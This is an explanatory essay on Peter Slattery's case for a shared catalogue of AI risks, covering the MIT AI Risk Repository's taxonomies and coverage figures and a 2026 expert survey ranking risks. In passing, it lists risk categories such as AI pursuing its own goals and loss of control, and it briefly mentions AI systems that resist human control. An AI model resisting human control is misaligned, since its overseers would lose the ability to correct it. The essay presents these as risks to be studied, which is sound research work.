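# Peter Slattery's public case for shared AI risk frameworks

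## Peter Slattery, the AI Risk Repository and the record of his public statements

Peter Slattery is a research scientist at MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that studies the technical and economic drivers of progress in computing. He led the AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks from artificial intelligence (AI), when it launched in August 2024. Since then he has argued in interviews, a podcast and online posts that people who make decisions about AI need a common list of what can go wrong. Universities, companies and governments already publish many risk frameworks, documents that list or classify risks from AI, but Slattery thinks that each covers only some of the risks and that they don't share a vocabulary. In ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, he worried that decision-makers might unknowingly rely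 on a partial overview, overlook something important and "develop collective blind spots".

Slattery's training is in social science methods more than in machine learning. His profile page at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy lists a PhD in information systems from the University of New South Wales and experience with literature reviews, interviews, experiments, surveys and structural equation modelling (a statistical technique for testing how variables depend on one another). This background suits the work because the repository is a literature review and its 2026 sequel is a survey of experts.

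Slattery's role has changed since the repository's launch, though several pages still list the old one. In August 2024 VentureBeat described him as an incoming postdoc and the project lead. The repository is now part of a wider programme, the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which also works on incidents, mitigations, governance and company practice. The initiative's *About Us* page lists Slattery as engagement lead. Alexander Saeri, a social psychologist who also works at the University of Queensland, directs the initiative, and Neil Thompson, the director of FutureTech, supervises it as principal investigator. Slattery helps run the initiative and often explains it in public. He also sits on an OECD expert group on AI incidents, according to the OECD's page *Peter Slattery*.

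### What the repository holds

The repository consists of a database of AI risks and two taxonomies for sorting them. The database is a spreadsheet that anyone may copy. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) filled it with risks copied one by one from published frameworks. They used the Society for Risk Analysis's definition of risk to define AI risk as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with developing or deploying AI. This covers both a chatbot that swears and one that helps someone build a weapon.

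Each entry records the source document's title, authors and year, the name and description that the document gives the risk, and the page number. A reader who doubts an entry can check it against that page. The team then adds codes from the two taxonomies.

The causal taxonomy sorts a risk by how it comes about, using three factors:

- **Entity:** does a human or an AI system make the decision or take the action that causes the risk?
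- **Intent:** is the outcome an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- **Timing:** does the risk occur before or after deployment? The team takes deployment to mean that end users, and not just developers, are using the product.

Each factor also has a third value, "Other", for risks that are ambiguous or fit both main values. A risk gets exactly one value per factor, so there are 27 possible combinations. The team adapted this scheme from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

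The domain taxonomy sorts risks by kind of hazard or harm. It began as a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas. The largest group of risks that did not fit those areas concerned the safety and failures of AI systems themselves, and it became the seventh domain.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
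| 2. Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
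| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Power centralization; inequality and worse employment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

(Anyone citing subdomains by number should take care with the fourth domain. Weapons are 4.2 and fraud is 4.3 in the paper, while the web page MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* has them the other way round.)

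### One risk, coded twice

Slattery and colleagues explain Yampolskiy's scheme with the example of someone using a large language model to generate fake news for political gain, which the scheme classifies as a danger that arises on purpose after deployment. Under their own causal taxonomy, the entity is Human because a person decides to do it, the intent is Intentional because that person wanted the false stories, and the timing is Post-deployment because the model is already in users' hands. This combination is the most common of the 27 and accounts for 18% of all risks in the database.

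The domain code for fake news depends on whether the falsehood is deliberate. Deliberate campaigns belong under Malicious actors and misuse, in the subdomain for disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. The first subdomain of Misinformation covers false information that AI systems produce inadvertently. The team acknowledges that AI-generated disinformation is relevant to both domains, and its rule for such cases is to pick the single most relevant one.

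If the framework had instead warned that a chatbot might invent a news story by mistake, the entity would be AI, the intent Unintentional, and the domain Misinformation, even though a voter might read the same false story in either case.

That sensitivity to wording is deliberate. The coders follow what the source document presents and try not to guess what its authors meant. One framework, for instance, includes the risk that the complicated set of software tools behind a language model could bring threats to the model. The coders marked the entity as "Other" because either a human or an AI could exploit the tools and the sentence doesn't specify which. This keeps entries faithful to their sources, but two frameworks that cover the same hazard can end up in different cells because one is worded more vaguely.

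At launch, Slattery said in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (2024) that AI systems caused 51% of the risks and humans 34%. With more frameworks in the database, the figures are now 42% for AI systems and 38% for humans. Both sets of figures reflect how authors phrased their warnings, not what causes harm in the world. The wording in the paper is more careful about this than in the interview.

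A single reviewer coded each risk and consulted the team when that seemed useful. Slattery and colleagues say they have not formally studied whether independent users can reliably sort new risks with the taxonomies. This gap matters more than it would in most literature reviews because the taxonomies are meant to give different users a shared vocabulary, and nobody yet knows how often two users would choose the same code for a risk.

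### From 777 risks to 1,725

The first version, in August 2024, held 777 risks from 43 frameworks. The team added 13 frameworks in December 2024, nine in April 2025 and nine more in December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). That brought the total to 74 frameworks. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in March 2026, puts the number of risks at 1,725.

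Most additions come from suggestions made by experts, by people who wrote earlier frameworks, or through a public form. The team turns down most suggestions. Between March and December 2025, it received 78 and accepted nine.

The 1,725 entries in the database are not all distinct risks, although VentureBeat wrote at launch of more than 700 "unique risks". If ten frameworks warn about biased hiring software, the database holds at least ten entries about it. When the total was 1,612, unfair discrimination and misrepresentation made up 6% of it, or close to a hundred entries in one subdomain. While the number of entries more than doubled, the number of subdomains rose only from 23 to 24, with the addition of multi-agent risks (harms that arise when AI systems interact with each other). There are probably two reasons for this: the first 43 frameworks already covered most kinds of risk, and the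 categories are broad enough to fit nearly any new entry.

The project's pages give different totals. The "About Us" page still lists more than 1,600 risks from more than 65 frameworks. The December 2025 announcement gives over 1,700 risks near the top, then repeats the older pair of figures further down. The home page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative combines the new number of risks with the old number of frameworks. These differences don't affect Slattery's argument, but a quoted total is of little use without a date.

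### A checklist that nobody had

Slattery told VentureBeat that the project began when his team set out to study how organizations respond to AI risks and wanted a fully comprehensive overview to use as a checklist. He said the classifications they found in the literature were "like pieces of a jigsaw puzzle: individually interesting and useful, but incomplete", so the team built the checklist first.

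Slattery gave the same account to other outlets. He said in TechCrunch's *MIT researchers release a repository of AI risks* (2024) that the team needed the database for its own project and had realized that many others needed it too. He told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that the team had contacted people working on risk evaluations and policy and found that they were struggling with the same lack of a comprehensive compilation. These are his recollections, and he names none of the people contacted. But Thompson, quoted separately in the launch coverage, also described the next step as research into how well organizations address different risks, which is consistent with Slattery's account.

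In that interview, Slattery named three purposes for the repository. It should give newcomers an overview of the field and let people who already work on AI risk in policy and practice see where their efforts overlap and where they fail to connect. The team also wanted to use it for its own research on how organizations respond.

The last of these came first historically, and it requires something different from the database. A list with a few errors and many near-duplicates can still give a newcomer a decent overview. But a researcher who wants to say that a company has ignored a risk needs stable categories that other people would apply in the same way, so the lack of a reliability study would matter most here. The planned AI Risk Index, which would compare what experts recommend with what organizations do, is the current form of that original project.

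### What he has said, and where

The written record of Slattery's public case is rather thin. It consists mainly of quotations of one to three sentences in articles by other people.

The largest group of Slattery's public statements dates from the repository's launch. Besides TechCrunch, VentureBeat and ITPro, he spoke to Forbes, whose article survives in a clip from MIT News. In it, he warns that people may wrongly believe they already share a complete understanding of AI risks. MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks* includes his comments on the lack of a shared vocabulary. Not all of these are independent interviews. TechCrunch and VentureBeat both quote him, in almost identical words, as saying that people like his team previously had to choose between a long literature review and a handful of partial frameworks. The similarity suggests a prepared statement, so the passage should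 be counted only once.

In an interview of 21 August 2024, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy printed Slattery's answers to five questions at some length, while the other sources quote him only briefly. The interview is the best single source for his reasoning in 2024, though the questions were friendly and the interviewer worked for an MIT body with which he and Thompson are both affiliated.

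His longest public statement is probably *State of AI Risk with Peter Slattery*, an episode of The Behavioral Design Podcast released on 16 April 2025. It runs for an hour and ten minutes and is hosted by Aline Holzwarth and Samuel Salzer. According to its written description, the episode covers risks from misinformation to existential threats, the "intellectual and emotional journey" of cataloguing them, and why shared understanding and behavioural science matter for the future of AI. The description establishes little beyond these topics. It also mentions a taxonomy built from more than 17,000 sources, which presumably means records that the team screened, since the database drew on 65 frameworks that month. The repository's website lists Salzer among the people thanked for feedback.

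His next public statements came in June 2026, with the expert survey. A press release of 3 June, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), includes one quotation from him, on weak incentives and the possible need for laws and treaties. On 11 June he posted his own summary of the survey, Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*. He said in the post that a language model had helped with the first draft, and that he had rewritten the text and endorsed the final version. The post is therefore good evidence of his views, though less so of how he would word them unaided.

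In July 2026 MIT Sloan published *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, which contains the longest run of recent quotations from Slattery, taken from an interview by Burnham. His emphasis had changed since 2024, when he talked mostly about what was missing from people's lists. In 2026 he described a key aim of the work as finding out "who needs to do what differently, and in what sort of coordination".

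Recorded talks add little that can be attributed to Slattery. The initiative counts more than 50 presentations and engagements, including talks at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the slides for the NIST talk, *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, name only Thompson. The two men are also easy to confuse in press coverage. The remark in ITPro about "starting with a comprehensive checklist" is Thompson's, though it closely resembles what Slattery told VentureBeat.

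## The literature review behind his claim that risk frameworks are fragmented

Slattery's quotations from August 2024 are short, but put side by side they make one argument:

1. Risk frameworks overlap little, and each leaves out many of the risks that others include.
2. Many people who make decisions about AI consult only one or two of them.
3. These people then believe that they have the full picture.
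4. As a result they miss some risks and put effort in the wrong places.

Slattery told MIT Sloan that people in different industries and fields discuss AI risks "without a shared vocabulary or consistent framework". In ITPro he added that the writing is scattered across journals, preprints and industry reports. He told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that people who have consulted one or two sources may think they understand everything when they are "navigating AI with significant blind spots". In a Forbes quotation that MIT News reproduces, he lists the consequences as critical oversights, inefficient use of resources and incomplete plans for reducing risk.

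Data from the literature review that produced the repository support only the claim about overlap. Slattery hedges the other claims with "may", "could" and "potentially", and he is right to, because the review examined documents, not their readers.

### How the team found the frameworks

Slattery and colleagues registered their plan in April 2024. On 4 April they searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and seven preprint servers. They looked for English-language records that combined a term for AI with a word like "framework" or "taxonomy" and a word like "risk" or "harm". These searches, together with citation searches and expert suggestions, produced 17,288 unique records.

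Two reviewers screened 7,945 of the 17,288 records and left the other 9,343 unread. They used ASReview, a program that learns from reviewers' decisions and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the top of the list. One of their rules for stopping was that the last 50 records had all been irrelevant.

As a safeguard, the reviewers had named four key papers that the screening had to find, and it found only three. A bug had pushed the fourth paper several thousand places down the queue. When they switched to a different model, the missing paper was among the first two records, and they kept screening until they again reached 50 irrelevant records in a row. The safeguard caught the error, although four papers are not many to test a search with.

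The team then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Of these, 21 came from the database search, 13 from following references and citations, and nine from experts. A systematic search by people who knew the field therefore found fewer than half of the frameworks they used. This is fairly good evidence for Slattery's point that the literature is scattered, though he doesn't seem to have used it.

To qualify, a document had to propose its own classification of AI risks and apply to more than one sector and place. The team excluded documents about a single category of risk, a very specific tool or the process of risk assessment. They added the rule against single-category documents after registering their plan, to keep only the most relevant material. The rule is reasonable for a review of broad frameworks, but a risk that rarely appears in the review may still be covered in the documents it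 excluded.

Five authors extracted the risks and three shared the coding. In a trial of the screening, two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 records. There is no agreement figure for the coding, which the coverage results depend on. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), a single author has extracted and coded the risks from each new batch of frameworks since the first release.

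Up to March 2025, the team accepted half of the documents people suggested (22 of 44), compared with about one in nine since then. The team may have now found most of the broad frameworks in English. More people may also be suggesting documents that don't fit the criteria.

### How much a single framework covers

Coverage is the share of the domain taxonomy's subdomains that a framework mentions. One coded risk is enough for a subdomain to count, however brief the treatment.

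| | August 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks included | 43 | 74 |
| Subdomains | 23 | 24 |
| Average coverage | 7.8 (34%) | 8 (33%) |
| Highest coverage | 16 (70%) | 20 (83%) |
| Lowest coverage | 2 (9%) | 1 (4%) |

The 2024 percentages are based on 41 frameworks because two of the 43 contained no risks that the team could code. Ten of the 41, or nearly a quarter, covered less than 20% of the subdomains, which means four at most. The top score of 16 belonged to a Google DeepMind paper on the ethics of AI assistants. (The summary of the 2024 paper gives the average as "7 out of 23 (34%)", which doesn't add up. Seven is the median and 34% is the mean.)

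Some of the launch coverage misreported these results. ITPro wrote that the frameworks "only mentioned 34% of the 23 subdomains", but together they mention all 23, because the subdomains came from them. The launch release from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, said that even the most thorough framework overlooks about 30% of the risks. That figure is a share of subdomains, not risks, as Slattery correctly said in his own interview.

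Average coverage has hardly changed since 2024, but the best frameworks now cover more. The 22 frameworks that the team added between December 2024 and April 2025 cover nearly 10 of 24 subdomains on average. One of them, by Gipiškis and colleagues, covers 20, all except unequal performance across groups, pollution of the information ecosystem, devaluation of human effort, and AI welfare. Someone who knew to choose that framework and read no other would miss much less than Slattery feared in 2024.

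Frameworks that each cover only eight subdomains could all cover the same eight, so low coverage doesn't imply low overlap. The overlap can be calculated from the number of frameworks that mention each subdomain. In 2024, unfair discrimination appeared in 26 of the 41 coded frameworks, so 40% of pairs of frameworks had it in common. Competitive dynamics appeared in five, so only about 1% of pairs did. Adding up these shares for all 23 subdomains shows that two frameworks picked at random had about three subdomains in common on average. If every framework had chosen its subdomains at random, the average would have been 2.6.

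The overlap was barely better than chance, which supports Slattery's remark to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that the risks overlapped less than he had expected. He also worried about people who consult "one or two sources". One randomly chosen framework covered a third of the subdomains on average, and two covered a little over half.

The review also supports his complaint about vocabulary. Only three of the 43 documents explicitly defined risk, each in a different way: as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, as an event's consequence combined with its likelihood, and as hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability. Nineteen didn't define what type of AI they were about. Slattery and colleagues also point out that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance, so a company could easily address one and record both as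 handled.

### The risks he was surprised to find so rarely

In the same interview, Slattery named three subdomains that he was surprised to see mentioned so infrequently. He gave the share of frameworks that mention each one, which is easy to confuse with the much smaller share of risks. The interview contains two correct figures for AI welfare, because the interviewer's introduction gives its share of risks (under 1%) and Slattery's answer gives its share of frameworks (2%).

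| Subdomain | Frameworks in 2024 | Share of risks in 2024 | Frameworks since |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI welfare and rights | 1 (2%) | under 1% | 2 of 74 (3%) in 2026 |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 5 (12%) | 1% | 10 of 63 (16%) in 2025 |
| Competitive dynamics | 5 (12%) | 1% | 13 of 63 (21%) in 2025 |

The 2024 counts are the same whether the total is 43 frameworks or the 41 coded ones. The 2025 figure in each row is the original five plus the frameworks that Slattery and colleagues had coded by then.

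A subject's share of the listed risks depends partly on how finely authors divide it. Security vulnerabilities and environmental harm each appeared in 32% of the 2024 frameworks, but security accounted for 7% of the risks and environmental harm for 2%, because authors who wrote about security listed more separate items. The share of frameworks is a better measure of what a reader might miss.

Competitive dynamics had surprisingly little coverage, but eight of the 22 frameworks added by April 2025 mention it. AI welfare is still almost absent, and multi-agent risks appear in just 7% of frameworks.

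These subjects may not be neglected, because the review left out documents about a single category of risk. A topic could have a large specialist literature and still score near zero. For example, Slattery and colleagues argue that AI welfare deserves attention and cite in support *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report on the subject that is not among the frameworks they reviewed.

The counts also depend on where the team drew the boundaries between subdomains. While revising its starting taxonomy, the team described one group of risks that didn't fit as "competitive dynamics or other failures of governance". It later split this group into two subdomains, and the governance one appeared in 32% of the 2024 frameworks. Each risk gets only one subdomain, so a warning that companies are racing ahead of regulators could be counted under governance failure and not under competitive dynamics.

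A risk may also be rare in the frameworks because it is minor, or because authors don't yet know what to do about it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests something like the second explanation for governance documents, which also give little coverage to AI welfare and multi-agent risks. It says some topics may be less mature in policy debates, or may lack technical and legal tools. The repository can't show which explanation is right because it doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, a limit that Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. The later survey addresses how seriously experts take competitive dynamics.

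### Why low coverage is partly built in

A more basic problem with the coverage figures is that the team built the subdomains from the frameworks themselves, so every specialised framework it includes makes the others look less complete.

Suppose that the whole literature consisted of three frameworks and six subdomains:

| Invented framework | What it covers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A guide to chatbots | Bias, privacy, false information | 3 of 6 (50%) |
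| A report on criminal misuse | Fraud, weapons | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| A paper on loss of control | AI pursuing its own goals | 1 of 6 (17%) |

Average coverage is 33%, almost exactly what the real review found, and no framework covers more than half of the subdomains. Yet each might cover its own subject perfectly. Adding a fourth framework that deals only with AI welfare raises the number of subdomains to seven. The chatbot guide's coverage then drops from 50% to 43% and the average falls to 25%, even though the first three frameworks haven't changed.

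This also happens in the real data, though to a smaller degree. Liu and colleagues' survey of language models covers 12 subdomains, so its coverage fell from 52% to 50% when multi-agent risks became the 24th subdomain. A report announced in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* describes three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven factors that make such failures more likely, but it counts as covering only one of the 24 subdomains. An article on how AI could harm nonhuman animals distinguishes intentional harms, unintentional harms and missed benefits, but it also counts as covering only one subdomain, environmental harm.

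Specialisation explains many of the lowest scores from 2024. Three of the ten frameworks under 20% are about artificial general intelligence, alignment and extreme risks. Another three, including Yampolskiy's, mainly classify how dangers come about. Slattery and colleagues recognise these as a different kind of framework, which is why they built two taxonomies. Scoring a causal framework by how many kinds of harm it lists is somewhat unfair, because that isn't its main purpose.

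But the objection explains little of the low coverage. Without those six frameworks, average subdomain coverage in 2024 rises only from 34% to 37%, even though most of the remaining 35 are fairly general.

The coding rules lower the figures a little further. A framework that treats deliberate and accidental falsehoods as a single risk gets credit for only one of them. It gets no credit for a risk it describes too vaguely to code, and 13% of the extracted risks never received a domain code. The coding also shows signs of inconsistency. In 2024 the team coded Stahl and Eke's paper on the ethics of ChatGPT as covering two subdomains, both socioeconomic or environmental, but also cited it when describing AI systems that resist human control.

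The team's starting point has the opposite effect for some frameworks. Slattery and colleagues concede that beginning with an existing taxonomy creates a particular "lens". They began with Weidinger's, and three papers by Weidinger and colleagues scored 13, 13 and 15 out of 23, all among the highest results. A team that started from a taxonomy of catastrophic risks might have divided those risks more finely and social harms less finely, which would have changed the ranking.

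Slattery and colleagues also criticise existing taxonomies for their overlapping categories. They acknowledge that their own domain taxonomy has the same fault. I don't think this is fatal, since AI risks probably can't be sorted into categories that never overlap, but it weakens the case for treating the older frameworks as defective and the new one as the remedy.

In VentureBeat's *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks*, Slattery likened the older frameworks to jigsaw pieces, a milder view of them than the coverage figures suggest. On this reading, the low scores are a reason to combine the frameworks rather than to fault any of them for being incomplete.

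### Whether readers are misled

The argument behind the jigsaw comparison depends on people who use the frameworks mistaking one piece for the whole, and the review has no evidence that they do. It didn't collect data on which frameworks policymakers or managers use, how many they read or how complete they believe their knowledge to be. Someone who reads a paper called *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* is unlikely to conclude that AI has no problem with biased hiring. The mistake is more plausible with general frameworks, because their titles suggest an overview of AI risk and their gaps are harder to notice.

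There is also little evidence that governance suffers. In 2024 Slattery and colleagues wrote that AI developers were more likely to present incomplete plans for reducing risk because no canonical list existed, and pointed to documents from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By 2026 they had softened this, writing that a range of partly overlapping frameworks "can lead to confusion and hide vulnerabilities" and that companies "may" present plans that address relatively few risks. The weaker wording is better, since a company can know about all 24 subdomains and still write a plan about three of them, because it considers those the most dangerous or because the others are expensive to fix. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats failures of implementation "despite apparent consensus" as a separate kind of problem, and a longer list would not solve those failures.

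Slattery's claim about blind spots wouldn't be very hard to test directly. Researchers could ask people who write AI policies to list the risks they consider relevant and say how complete they think the list is, then show them the 24 subdomains and see what they add. If most people added several risks that they agreed were important, that would support the claim, which currently lacks such evidence. If they added little, or said they had left the others out on purpose, the fragmentation would be real but mostly harmless.

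## The expert survey and the risks he now stresses

The repository doesn't rank its 24 subdomains of risk. Cyberattacks and AI welfare get one each, and a company with a small budget can't work on all 24 at once. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to rank them in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm each subdomain might do between 2025 and 2030, who would suffer it and who should prevent it. Slattery helped conceive and design the study, but others analysed the data and wrote the first draft, so its wording is weak evidence of his own views.

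### How the survey worked

The team ran a Delphi study, a multi-round expert survey in which participants see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November the panellists saw the earlier ratings and each other's written reasons, then kept or changed their answers. Of the 272 panellists, 214 finished all three rounds.

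Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in each of two scenarios. The levels were negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments continue what they already do but add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The team deliberately gave no further detail, so panellists may have imagined quite different policies.

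A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the global collapse of democracy. The full scale covered ten kinds of harm. According to MIT FutureTech's interactive version of the results, panellists had to use the highest level that applied when several kinds of harm were possible. A loss of more than $100 billion would therefore count as catastrophic even if nobody died.

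### Why there are two lists of five

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, though none of the 24 fell below 5%. Those five are not the same as the five with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Expected severity (1 to 5) | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
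|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 7% |
| Environmental harm | outside the top five | 17% | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | outside the top five | above 10% | 11% |

(The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from PPC Land, a marketing news site that covered the study.)

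Expected severity is a probability-weighted average of all five levels of harm, not the chance of catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic harm. Scoring the levels from 1 to 5 gives an expected severity of 2.55. A risk can therefore rank high because it is very likely to do fairly serious harm, even if catastrophe is less likely, as with false information. Environmental harm has a higher chance of catastrophe than false information, but the panel assigned more of the remaining probability to the lower levels.

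Competitive dynamics and environmental harm both start at about 17%, but in the mitigation scenario the first falls by ten points and the second by only five. One panellist thought developers could ease competition fairly easily, for instance by forming a mutual insurance company and policing each other through it. Another expected data centres to keep straining energy supplies whatever happens. Part of the drop for competitive dynamics may also come from the scenario itself, because it assumes that companies and governments try to reduce risks, and rivalry is one of the main things that stops them.

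The order within each list means little. Three risks tie for first place on expected severity, and the fifth is only 0.05 points behind. The 95% confidence interval for a catastrophe from competitive dynamics runs from 12.0% to 21.6%, which overlaps the intervals for the other four risks in the top five.

### Who is exposed and who should act

The panel also rated seven kinds of actor on their vulnerability to each risk and their responsibility for addressing it. It rated AI users and "affected stakeholders" (people affected by AI decisions even if they don't use the systems) as most vulnerable, with median ratings of 4 to 5 out of 5 for nearly all risks. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) got 4 to 5 for responsibility, while affected stakeholders got 2 to 3. In his forum post, Slattery calls this mismatch a responsibility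 gap.

The gap is less specific to AI than its name suggests. Saeri and colleagues compare it to aviation, where passengers die in crashes that manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing. They argue that the difference lies in enforcement. Aviation has mandatory standards and liability rules that put pressure on the responsible parties, while AI has few equivalents. Slattery told MIT Sloan that competition leaves labs and governments with "limited incentives to slow down or invest sufficiently in safety", so laws and treaties may become necessary.

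That is a reasonable inference, but the panel didn't vote on it, and the team never asked which mitigations would work. Even so, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* introduces its call for enforceable rules and international coordination with the words "Experts point to three implications". Some panellists argued for regulation in their comments, but that is weaker evidence than a survey finding. The panel also thought developers had something to lose, giving them median vulnerability ratings of 3 to 4 because of lawsuits, damage to their reputation and regulation.

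The responsibility score is also hard to interpret, because it combines an actor's duty to deal with a risk, its ability to do so and its part in causing the harm. One panellist rated governance actors "minimally responsible" for fraud, reasoning that judges aren't responsible for crimes, but thought these actors should hold others to account. Many of those who gave governance actors a 5 probably had that role in mind. The panellists were mostly assigning responsibility to other people. Of the 227 who named their type of employer, nine worked at frontier AI companies and 12 in government.

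The panel judged information, national security and finance the most vulnerable of 14 sectors. The information sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. Health care also scored high on loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance. Accommodation and food services scored low, but that category includes charities and religious organizations, and some panellists objected that this grouping hid a serious vulnerability. One cited the 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross, which compromised data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

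### What Slattery takes from the ranking

In an interview with Burnham, Slattery explains his concern about three of the top five. Hacking worries him because AI is good at coding and finding patterns, and most modern infrastructure runs on software. People who couldn't hack before may now be able to, and skilled hackers can work faster. He says coding and hacking are among the areas where AI capability is growing fastest.

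On dangerous capabilities, he stresses that AI makes difficult and harmful tasks easier, from persuasion and surveillance to building chemical or biological weapons. The definition the panel rated also covers mass harm from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals or fail, with no malicious person involved. The interview alone would give a business reader a good account of misuse but very little about loss of control.

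Slattery calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Companies or countries that expect a large advantage from AI have reasons to move quickly, resist constraints and spend too little on safety. A developer that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage for a benefit that everyone shares. These pressures explain why he now wants to find out "who needs to do what differently", and why he also asks about coordination.

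It also weakens his case for a common list, because better knowledge of the risks doesn't fix bad incentives. The list might help regulators decide what to require of a lab, but it gives the lab no new reason to hold back a model when a rival is about to release one.

His advice to business leaders is more conventional. He says they should keep what already works but treat AI as a new paradigm. He wants them to review each of their business processes and consider where AI could help, how it could change the wider ecosystem and whether it could disrupt the products they sell. Because AI changes so quickly, they have to keep doing this review. They needn't wait for perfect forecasts or regulations, and can add AI risk to their existing discussions about cybersecurity, privacy and business continuity.

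This advice is sensible, but little of it depends on the survey, and most of it is for companies that use AI rather than the developers and governments that the panel held most responsible. A bank, for example, can prepare for AI-assisted fraud but can't do much about a race between labs.

### Rarely mentioned, highly ranked

Competitive dynamics, one of the three subdomains Slattery was surprised to find so rarely in 2024, now ties for the highest expected severity. Unfair discrimination, which Slattery and colleagues found in most frameworks, is in neither list of five. Someone who had read only one framework in 2024 would probably have missed a risk that specialists put near the top. This supports Slattery's claim about blind spots better than anything in the literature review, which couldn't show whether the missing risks mattered.

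The support has limits. At most 68 panellists rated the severity of competitive dynamics, and all of them had named it as an area of their expertise. When the whole panel could pick three top concerns from all 24 risks, competitive dynamics was not among the five most chosen, which were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each). Some frameworks may also leave competition out on purpose, because they list harms and competition is a cause of harm.

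Another of Slattery's three surprises is pollution of the information ecosystem, or "loss of consensus reality" in the survey's shorthand. It is in neither list of five, but it ties for fourth among the top concerns. The case for calling it a blind spot is therefore weaker than the case for competitive dynamics, though more than a fifth of the panel chose it.

AI welfare, the third surprise, got low severity ratings, but Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main charts and warn against concluding that it is unimportant. None of the ten kinds of harm covered harm to an AI system, so panellists were told to adapt the column on human rights, which many found difficult. Some considered whether AI systems might suffer, while others considered whether people would make bad decisions because they wrongly believed that AI systems could suffer. One panellist was more than 99.999% sure that there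 was no risk, but added that if there was one, the suffering might be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. The survey can't show whether the frameworks were right to ignore the subject.

Nor could it reveal a blind spot in the repository itself, since the panel rated only the 24 subdomains that the repository already had.

### How far to trust the percentages

The team recruited people through its own database of experts, their nominations of colleagues, a public self-nomination form and professional networks. Of 826 people invited through the first two routes, 163 (20%) completed the survey, so the other 109 panellists presumably came through the form and the networks. Panellists needed two years of relevant work or three substantive research contributions. Among those whose region is known, 79% were from Europe or North America, three were from Latin America and the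 Caribbean, and two from Africa. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but according to Saeri and colleagues it did not influence the data or the analysis.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried about it than those who don't. Letting panellists choose which risks to rate adds a second selection effect, because people who specialise in a danger tend to think it matters. Different people also rated different risks. Up to 163 rated lack of transparency, but no more than 34 rated environmental harm, which stayed above 10% with mitigation. Differences between the ratings of two risks may therefore partly reflect who rated them.

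The panellists agreed more on some questions than on others. For vulnerability, consensus required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median. The panel reached it for 81% of the pairings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" and for 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". On severity, panellists disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe. Another gave discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm, a 30% chance of severe harm and no chance of catastrophe. The published figures are averages of such answers, so a figure of 17% doesn't mean that most panellists gave an answer close to 17%.

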